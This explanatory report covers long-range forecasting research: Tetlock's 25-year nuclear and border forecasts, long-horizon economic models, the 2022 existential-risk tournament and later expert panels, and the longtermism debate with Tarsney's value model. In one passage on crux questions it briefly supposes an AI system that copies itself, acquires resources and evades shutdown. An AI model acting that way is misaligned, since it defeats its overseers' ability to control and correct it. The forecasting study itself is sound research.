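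| Nuclear: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear: no-change rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: no-change rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Over all three periods, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

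The base-rate rule had an advantage over every forecaster, because the researchers calculated the rates from what happened later. Beating it is still less impressive than it sounds, since it gives Sweden and Pakistan the same probability. A better rule might give 50% to each of the seven countries that Tetlock and colleagues name as having an active weapons programme or an undeclared bomb (India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya) and zero to the rest. It would have scored 0.071 at 25 years. The generalists did slightly worse than that, but the specialists did better, so the specialists knew more than which countries were under suspicion.

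### Why the specialists did better on bombs

Specialists had given the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average 72% chance of doing so, while the others had given them 52%. For countries that did not go nuclear, the averages were 9% and 13%. Of the specialists' forecasts above 50%, 23% were false alarms, compared with 45% for the others, which suggests that the specialists did not catch more cases simply by raising the alarm more often.

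One forecaster, who explained their 1997 forecasts in writing, thought that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006, nine years after the forecast.

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast says he thinks technical knowledge made the difference. He argues that outsiders underestimate how difficult it is to build a bomb, whereas any well-informed person can follow a border dispute. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report two other explanations in their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. Every nuclear programme needs much the same materials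 and skills, while borders change for many different reasons. Etel Solingen suggests that generalists expected any threatened country with enough money and engineers to want a bomb, and overlooked the domestic politics and sanctions that hold many countries back.

The forecasts for individual countries partly support Solingen. The generalists gave Saudi Arabia 14% and Taiwan 7%, while the specialists gave them 6% and 1%. But errors this small hardly affect a Brier score. Judging by the average forecasts, about three quarters of the specialists' lead at 25 years came from the higher probabilities they gave to India, Pakistan and North Korea.

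### How much three countries can prove

The result therefore depends heavily on three countries. The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat each combination of country, survey year and time span as a separate observation. For example, Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 count as five successes for anyone who expected them.

The scale was also crude, because forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%. The researchers told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and as a result 65% of answers were zero. The rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but it hides whether a forecaster thought an event had a 4% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, which is the difference that matters most for catastrophes.

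Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The only alternative they judged at least moderately plausible was that Iran built a bomb before 2022. Counting Iran as a nuclear power increases the specialists' lead from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had put the chance of an Iranian bomb at 52% on average, compared with 46% for the others. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also built bombs, everyone would have scored much worse, but the specialists would still have led by 0.36.

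In their later reply, Tetlock and colleagues are more cautious and write that the specialists' lead "would vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb had set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. Their earlier calculation does not support this for a chain of four countries, though a longer chain could have that effect. The specialists lead partly because they correctly expected most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they would have scored worse if most countries had done so.

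Poast has a different complaint, which is that yes-or-no questions miss the most useful predictions. In 1990 John Mearsheimer, a scholar of international relations, predicted that Europe would return to its violent past if NATO dissolved. NATO grew instead, and the large western powers stayed at peace with one another. Poast considers the forecast quite accurate, which is too generous, because NATO never dissolved and so the forecast was never tested. But he is right that a government needs to know what would raise or lower a risk, which a probability alone does not show.

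### Economic averages over 25 years

Economists have far longer records to work with. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses 136 series of yearly figures, most of them starting in the 1870s. The series cover ten quantities, including growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries.

They tested the forecasting models on historical data. For growth in income per person, they gave each model the figures for 1871 to 1918 and had it produce a range that should have a 68% chance of containing the average for the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Then they moved the forecast date forward one year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. If a model is well calibrated, about 68% of the actual averages fall within its ranges.

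The models were very simple. One of them assumes that a quantity tends to return to its long-run average after a good or bad year. It worked well for quantities that behave this way, such as growth and inflation. In the typical series, its ranges contained the actual average 70% of the time at 10 years and 66% at 25 years. At 50 years the figure fell to 54% and varied widely between series.

Interest rates and exchange rates can drift for decades without returning to an average. The best model for these used the current value as its forecast, with a range that widened at longer horizons. It was reasonably well calibrated at 10 years and, less clearly, at 25. Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated at 50 years for either kind of quantity.

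These results show that a forecaster can be honest about uncertainty over 25 years, which is easier than being precise. For the drifting quantities, the best model's ranges at 25 years were typically more than six times as wide as those of the simplest model, which assumed no drift and was nearly always wrong. The forecasts are for averages over the whole period, so booms and slumps partly cancel out. A pension fund can use such an average, but it can't be used to predict when a crash will come.

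The 136 series provide less evidence than one might expect. Each is long enough for only about four non-overlapping 25-year periods, or two 50-year ones. The countries also went through the same world wars and oil shocks, so their records are not independent. Nearly all are rich and have kept good statistics for 150 years, so their economies are probably steadier than most.

### Sceptics and meliorists

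Tetlock divides opinion on long-range political forecasting into two camps. Radical sceptics believe that small accidents soon change the course of history, so any apparent foresight is luck. Moderate meliorists believe that some subjects can be predicted decades ahead and others can't, and that people can learn to tell which.

Each camp can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can call the nuclear specialists lucky, and meliorists can blame the border specialists' failure on rushed answers, although that excuse is weak because the nuclear specialists were rushed too. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want both sides to state their predictions before the next study. In their example, sceptics expect specialists to have no lead beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while meliorists expect a lead of 0.2, give or take 0.15.

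The nuclear specialists' lead of 0.40 differs from the sceptics' prediction by four times the sceptics' margin, and from the meliorists' prediction by well under twice the meliorists' margin. The border result fits the sceptics' prediction better. Tetlock and colleagues proposed these numbers after seeing the data, and picked the questions to give forecasters a chance, so the results don't yet refute either side. But the strongest form of scepticism, that nobody can foresee anything in politics 25 years ahead, is hard to maintain, because even on borders, where expertise didn't help, both groups did somewhat better than a base-rate rule that used hindsight.

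### From 25 years to a century

The forecasters' errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons. Some of this growth occurs because the questions get harder over longer periods, as more borders change in 25 years than in five. This affects the base-rate rule too, so comparing the forecasters with the rule better shows how quickly their knowledge lost its value. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the rule's at ten years but only about an eighth smaller at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about two thirds smaller than the rule's at ten years and half the rule's at 25.

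Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to these scores, which cover only three points in time, and extended them. In this projection, just after 50 years the border forecasts become no better than giving every event a 50% chance, while the nuclear forecasts stay better than that for a century. The 50% guess is an easy standard, since a forecaster who knows only the correct base rate never does worse. Compared with the base rate, the border forecasters had little advantage left at 25 years.

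A more basic difficulty is Popper's point that we cannot predict new knowledge. The nuclear specialists had to judge which governments would want a bomb and could get the materials. They did not have to foresee any discovery, because engineers had known how to build a bomb since 1945. Over a century, the important questions may concern things that nobody can ask about yet, just as nobody could have asked about the bomb in 1900.

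The 1997 group did make one forecast for a full century, the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Average forecast | By 2007 | By 2022 | By 2047 | By 2097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists' figures are more consistent with each other than the others' are. A constant risk of 5% per decade adds up to 40% over a century, which is exactly what the specialists said. A constant risk of 13% per decade would add up to 75%, far above the others' 42%, so the others must have expected the risk to fall or misjudged how it accumulates.

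No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the specialists also have the better scores so far. A single war before 2007 would have reversed this, giving them a worse average Brier score than the others (0.85 against 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring such forecasts with logarithms, which gives a much larger penalty for assigning a tiny probability to a disaster that then happens. If one expert says 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores after the disaster are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a better reason not to dismiss a catastrophe.

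The specialists' better record does not help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for 2097, because those forecasts are almost identical. Both could also be wrong. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war would be likely if the yearly risk were 0.1%, but would still happen more than a quarter of the time if it were 5%.

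## The 2022 tournament on human extinction and what its first results showed

The quick, rounded answers of the 1997 survey would be too crude for human extinction, where people disagree about whether the chance this century is one in ten or one in ten thousand. In 2022 Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute spent four months on such questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

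The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had proven records on questions that resolve within about two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate, typically at universities, research labs or think tanks. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and end up with similar estimates.

### How the tournament worked

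*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first answered alone. They then discussed their answers in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts, and could revise them. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of argument. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise their answers once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

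The tournament had 59 main questions, many covering several dates, and the institute counts 172 in all. Some concerned the near future, such as the price of hydrogen in 2024. Others asked for the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or of extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. Perhaps nothing in recorded history meets this definition of a catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* that the Black Death killed about 20% of the world's people, but took decades to do so.

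The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030, and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Questions about 2050 and 2100 needed a different kind of reward.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

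The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a probability and predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions came to the actual answers. If the others are careful and have seen the same evidence, the best way to predict their answers is to study that evidence, so the reward should encourage people to do that.

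People do seem to put in effort when they are rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,284 people answered ten forecasting questions. Those who earned money by predicting superforecasters' answers spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those who earned it by predicting the events themselves.

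But effort doesn't protect against an error that everyone shares. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10% and nearly everyone believes it is 1%. Forecasters then get the top score by predicting that the others will say 1%. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people know one another's opinions, so a high score is evidence about the disaster only if those opinions are sound.

Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, but the median among the top fifth of scorers was 0.088%. For experts, the median was 3% overall and 0.24% among the top fifth, which was only five people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are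 a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

The pattern may also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. When most answers are low, someone with a low estimate who makes this assumption will score well, and someone with a high estimate who makes it will score badly, whichever of them is right about AI.

### What the two groups predicted

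The first row below gives the median estimates for all causes together, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The other rows compare superforecasters with specialists in the subject.

| By 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
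| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The organisers asked about pandemics on this scale in separate surveys because their funders worried that open discussion could spread dangerous ideas. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, while biology experts gave them 3%. For natural pathogens, the two groups nearly agreed, at 1% and 0.85%.

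The groups were furthest apart on AI. They also ranked the dangers differently, since superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. However, both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors on remote islands, whereas an AI system might hunt them down.

The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to less than 0.5%, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. They may have been allowing for dangers not on the list. Even if they were not, the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people each put the risk of extinction at 1%, one because of AI, one because of nuclear war and one because of pathogens, and each gives the other two causes zero. The median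 for each cause is then zero, while the median for the total is 1%.

### Why months of argument changed so little

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they didn't risk being embarrassed by the right answer. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

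The overestimates suggest bias, but the extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of it, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous after 2040 would make the same forecasts.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI will go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant often waited more than a week for replies, and by then had forgotten the details.

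The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

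They also searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Even the best one would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average. One question was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

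Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics may also think society is generally good at containing dangers. In the main tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too, which suggests some of the disagreement has little to do with AI.

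### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst of the groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

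Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well, so this result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancel out. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

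The biggest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
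| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI mathematics has since moved far beyond school competitions, and in November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. The experts were therefore closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on these two technologies, which helps to explain why neither group was more accurate overall.

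Dividing the experts' probability of each AI result by the superforecasters' gives a simple measure of how strongly that result favours the experts' view of AI progress. For the olympiad, the ratio is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. They all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are stronger evidence than one result but much weaker than four independent ones.

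Most of the disagreement about extinction would remain even if the experts proved right about how fast AI will advance. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that cheap AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

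### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The institute had hoped to use the short-range questions to learn whose estimates of extinction to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The better forecasters disagreed about as much as the worse ones did, so following them doesn't help in choosing between 1% and 6%.

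One of the two estimates may still be better than the other, but the record so far doesn't show which, partly because worried and unworried people gave similar answers to many of the questions. If both groups give an event in 2030 a 30% chance, the outcome won't show which group forecasts better.

The result also weakens the case for following the people with high reciprocal scores, who gave lower estimates of risk. If they gave lower estimates because they were better forecasters, the people who proved accurate by 2025 should have given lower estimates too, but they did not.

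More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on which the groups did disagree. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave it 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%. Even a group that correctly forecasts when such AI arrives could be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

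### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. The organisers found it hard to recruit experts, and 51% of the experts who took part dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. Only about 30 specialists answered the questions on AI risk, and McCluskey noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning.

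The organisers acknowledged that their experts were not representative of their fields, so the 6% figure is a poor guide to what specialists in general believe. This sampling problem matters less for the superforecasters' 1%, but they may have had the opposite bias. Many of them suspected that the AI progress of 2022 was hype, and the tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out. When the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, most kept their estimates.

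Forecasters on the website Metaculus also have a good record, but in the summer of 2022 their estimate for a very similar question about global catastrophe was 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' 9%. Alexander suggests that this is because the site attracts people who already worry about such risks, which would mean that the forecast depends heavily on who makes it.

### Very small probabilities

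The wording of a question can matter even more. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, and their median answer was 5% when they replied in percentages. When they replied in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The difference could come from the format, the examples or both.

A member of the institute's staff replied that the effect should be smaller for both groups, because experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between the two groups. If giving estimates as odds had lowered the experts' figures by a factor of only 100, their 6% would have become 0.06%. Karger said of such questions that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

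The background material on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. An expert with no firm view might easily have settled near that figure. Using the median limits the effect of a few absurd answers, such as the handful that put the risk of extinction at exactly zero, but it can't correct for a number that has influenced everybody.

### Newer panels

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to track how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year later. An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but it fits the tendency of forecasters in the 2022 tournament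 to expect slower progress than occurred.

In May and June 2026 the panel again forecast the risk of catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. This time the Forecasting Research Institute asked for conditional estimates, reported in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that it causes such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimate is 10%. Conditional estimates are more useful than a single number because a reader who disagrees with the experts about how fast AI will advance can still use their views on its dangers.

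The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters thought this was more likely than the experts did, at 70% compared with 62%. So they expect AI to do serious harm, though in 2022 they had doubted that the harm would reach a tenth of humanity.

Readers can also easily mistake one kind of forecast for another. One of the panel's questions asked people to predict what others would say, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the event itself. It corrected the mistake after a reader pointed it out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

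### Acting on numbers that may be opinions

Some critics conclude that estimates of human extinction are closer to opinion polls than to forecasts, because there is no base rate for an event that has never happened. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once".

Karger answers that governments rely on such estimates anyway. A politician who calls for a law against engineered pandemics must believe that the risk is large enough to matter, but seldom gives a figure. Collecting and publishing estimates is useful even if both groups are wrong, because people then have specific numbers to dispute, but this is only a weak reason to believe the estimates.

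Sometimes a rough number is enough. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's figures to ask whether a year of scientific progress does more harm than good, given that it brings closer the day when small groups can design deadly viruses. In its simplest version, a parent cares about one child and one grandchild. A year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.39% better through higher income and better health. It also exposes both descendants to one more dangerous year, with a chance d of dying in it. The gain equals the loss when

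2d = 0.39%,

so science is worth having if d is below about 0.2%. A fuller model lowers the limit to 0.12%. The tournament's forecasts imply a yearly risk of between 0.002% and 0.04%, so the answer is the same whichever group is right. But the upper figure is only a third of the limit, and an error of that size is easy to imagine when the wording of a question can change answers so much.

When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although the experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. When the final survey asked superforecasters to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks, they put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk deserved less money in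 total than nuclear risk, but was so short of funds that an extra dollar would do more good there.

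## The argument for putting the distant future first, and how unpredictability weakens it

How much to spend on preventing extinction depends partly on what extinction would destroy. It would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive. Strong longtermists also count everyone who would otherwise have lived later, perhaps over millions of years, and conclude that what is best to do today depends mainly on its effects on the very distant future. This is true only if people today can change the distant future in a direction they can foresee, and the record of forecasts over even 25 years gives little reason to expect that they can.

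### The case for strong longtermism

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the standard version of this argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. It goes roughly as follows.

1. A benefit matters equally whenever it happens.
2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. Some things that people can do now would make the far future better in expectation.
4. Therefore, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future.

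The conclusion is about which options are best. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to choose these options. That claim needs a separate argument, because someone might have a duty to keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. The far future here can begin as little as a hundred years from now.

The first premise is hard to deny. A landmine that injures a child does the same harm whether the child steps on it next year or in eighty years. Some critics think longtermism would be false even if people had good ways of helping vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows that these critics have to give up some very plausible moral principles. One option is to deny that bringing happy people into existence does any good. On that view, the generations that extinction would prevent are no loss, but improving the lives of people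 who will exist anyway would still be important.

For the second premise, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives a simple calculation. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future lives is

0.001 × 10,000,000 × 10 billion = 100 trillion.

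If people might settle other planets or create conscious computer programs, the number is much larger. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, ten billion times as many, according to the *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant, a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting a billion years is not a cautious estimate, because it requires a yearly risk below seven in a billion. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 implies a yearly risk of about 0.013%, which makes the chance of lasting a billion years effectively zero. The 0.1% is therefore a guess about whether humanity will one day become almost perfectly safe.

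Greaves and MacAskill defend the third premise by looking for states of the world that tend to last. Extinction is the clearest example, and a lasting world government might be another. People who don't know what to do can also fund research or save money for later.

### Which differences last

Anyone can make some difference to the world a billion years from now. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) gives the example of shining a laser pointer into the sky. Some of the light will still be crossing empty space by then, in a direction the person chose, but this will make nobody better or worse off.

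Even when an action makes a difference that matters, the difference tends to fade. Its persistence is how long it lasts before other events erase it. A revolution might abolish a country's improved courts two centuries after a reformer improved them, or the country might eventually have copied the same reform from a neighbour anyway. Longtermists reply that the future's size makes up for the fading, since a small chance of influencing trillions of lives can be worth more than a certainty of helping a few. Whether it does depends on whether the influence shrinks faster than the stakes grow.

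Preventing extinction looks promising because extinction is permanent. But *A critical analysis of the case for strong longtermism* points out that the argument works only if there are persistent states other than extinction, so survival has to last too. If somebody saves humanity this century and it dies out in the next, the rescue adds about a hundred years of survival instead of a possible billion.

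### Tarsney's model for a future on Earth

Tarsney compares two ways for a foundation to spend $1 million. It can give the money to people in extreme poverty or fund work to prevent extinction, such as research on dangerous new pathogens. He defines one unit of value as the good that the cash would do, which he puts at 3,000 years of healthy life. The research is better if its expected value is more than one unit.

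In his model, the benefits begin a thousand years from now, and on a permanently Earth-bound future they depend on three numbers.

- **p** is how much the $1 million raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.
- **v** is the value of each year in which humanity exists. Tarsney assumes six billion years of healthy life per calendar year, about as much as today, which comes to 2 million units.
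- **r** is the yearly rate of events that erase the difference.

An erasing event can be a later catastrophe that kills everyone, after which the earlier rescue no longer matters. It can also be the arrival of a replacement. If another intelligent species would evolve and build a civilisation after humanity died out, humanity's survival makes less difference than it seems.

To estimate p, Tarsney starts with all the work that humanity could do. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year for a thousand years makes 10^16 hours. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. He guesses that if humanity did nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. The foundation's share of that point is

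p = 0.01 × 2 × 10^-12 = 2 × 10^-14.

Tarsney thinks this figure is much too low, because the first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last. But he uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

The chance that no erasing event happens within t years is e^(-rt). Adding this up over all future years gives 1/r, the average number of years that the difference lasts. The expected value of the research is therefore about

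p × v/r = (4 × 10^-8)/r.

The Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, perhaps in 500 million years, but this hardly changes the result unless r is extremely small. The research does more good than the cash only if r is below about 4 × 10^-8, or one erasing event every 25 million years on average. If erasing events instead came once every million years on average, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, the research would be worth 0.04 units, a twenty-fifth of the good done by the cash.

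This result, which looks bad for longtermism, depends on p as much as on r. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That makes p one in ten million, five million times Tarsney's figure. The research would then be the better option even if the chance of an erasing event were nearly 20% a year. Todd's number is also a guess, so for a future on Earth the model mostly shows how much the result depends on p, which nobody has measured.

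### If people settle other stars

Tarsney's second version assumes that people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The settled region is a growing sphere, so it contains eight times as many stars when the time since settlement began doubles. Each star supports 300 million people on average, which is worth 100,000 units a year.

The Milky Way has about 2.2 stars for every 100,000 cubic light years. After t years of settlement, the number of settled stars is

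(4/3)π × (0.1t)^3 × 0.000022 ≈ (9.2 × 10^-8) × t^3.

Multiplying this by the value per star, by p and by the chance that nothing has erased the difference, and adding up over all years, gives approximately

(1.1 × 10^-15)/r^4.

In this version, the growing stakes outweigh the fading influence for a long time. With r at one in 100,000, the yearly benefit peaks after 300,000 years, and nearly all of the total benefit comes within the first million. Because r appears to the fourth power, a rate ten times lower makes the research 10,000 times more valuable. The threshold is now about 0.000182, or one erasing event every 5,500 years. The table gives the expected value of the research as a multiple of the cash's value.

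| Erasing events per year (r) | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.00115 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 0.004 | 111,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.04 | 158 million |

(In the last row the formula gives too high a figure, because settlers run out of Milky Way and reach the emptier space beyond it.)

The 2023 version of Tarsney's paper compares the research with a better use of the money, vitamin A supplements, which save a child's life for about $3,000. The million dollars then buys 10,000 years of healthy life rather than 3,000. With settlement, the threshold for r falls only to 0.000135, because a small change in r offsets a threefold change in the benchmark.

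The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of what r might be. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 implies a yearly rate of about 0.00013, and the experts' 6% implies about 0.0008. If these rates continued forever and people settled the stars, the research would be worth about 4 units in the 2020 model at the superforecasters' rate and 0.003 at the experts'. So people who are more worried about extinction have less reason to care about the distant future, because they should expect humanity to die out sooner. The research could also prevent more harm if the danger is greater, but a sixfold difference in risk does not make up for a 1,400-fold difference in value.

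Longtermists who think the present risk is high usually avoid this problem by expecting the risk to fall. They think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which better defences or settlements on many planets will protect it. Tarsney starts his calculation a thousand years from now partly for this reason, but he also notes that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the dangers that worry people most today. If Popper is right that nobody can foresee new knowledge, nobody can foresee the dangers it will bring either. This leaves little support for a very low r beyond the thought that it is possible, though it is no reason to expect the risk to stay high.

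The value of survival is also uncertain. Tarsney mentions the possibility that civilisations drift unpredictably between good and terrible conditions. If so, humanity's survival might have little value on average, even if it lasted for millions of years.

### Not knowing the rate, and relying on tiny chances

Tarsney doesn't think anyone should choose a single value for r. Being unsure about it makes the case for longtermism much stronger. Suppose that people will settle the stars, and that a donor sees a 99.9% chance that r is 0.001 and a 0.1% chance that it is 0.000001. The research is almost worthless if r is 0.001 but worth 158 million units if r is 0.000001, so its expected value is about 158,000 units.

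The donor's average value for r is still 0.000999, and putting that into the formula would give about 0.001 units. The two results differ so much because almost all the value lies in the futures where humanity turns out to be very safe.

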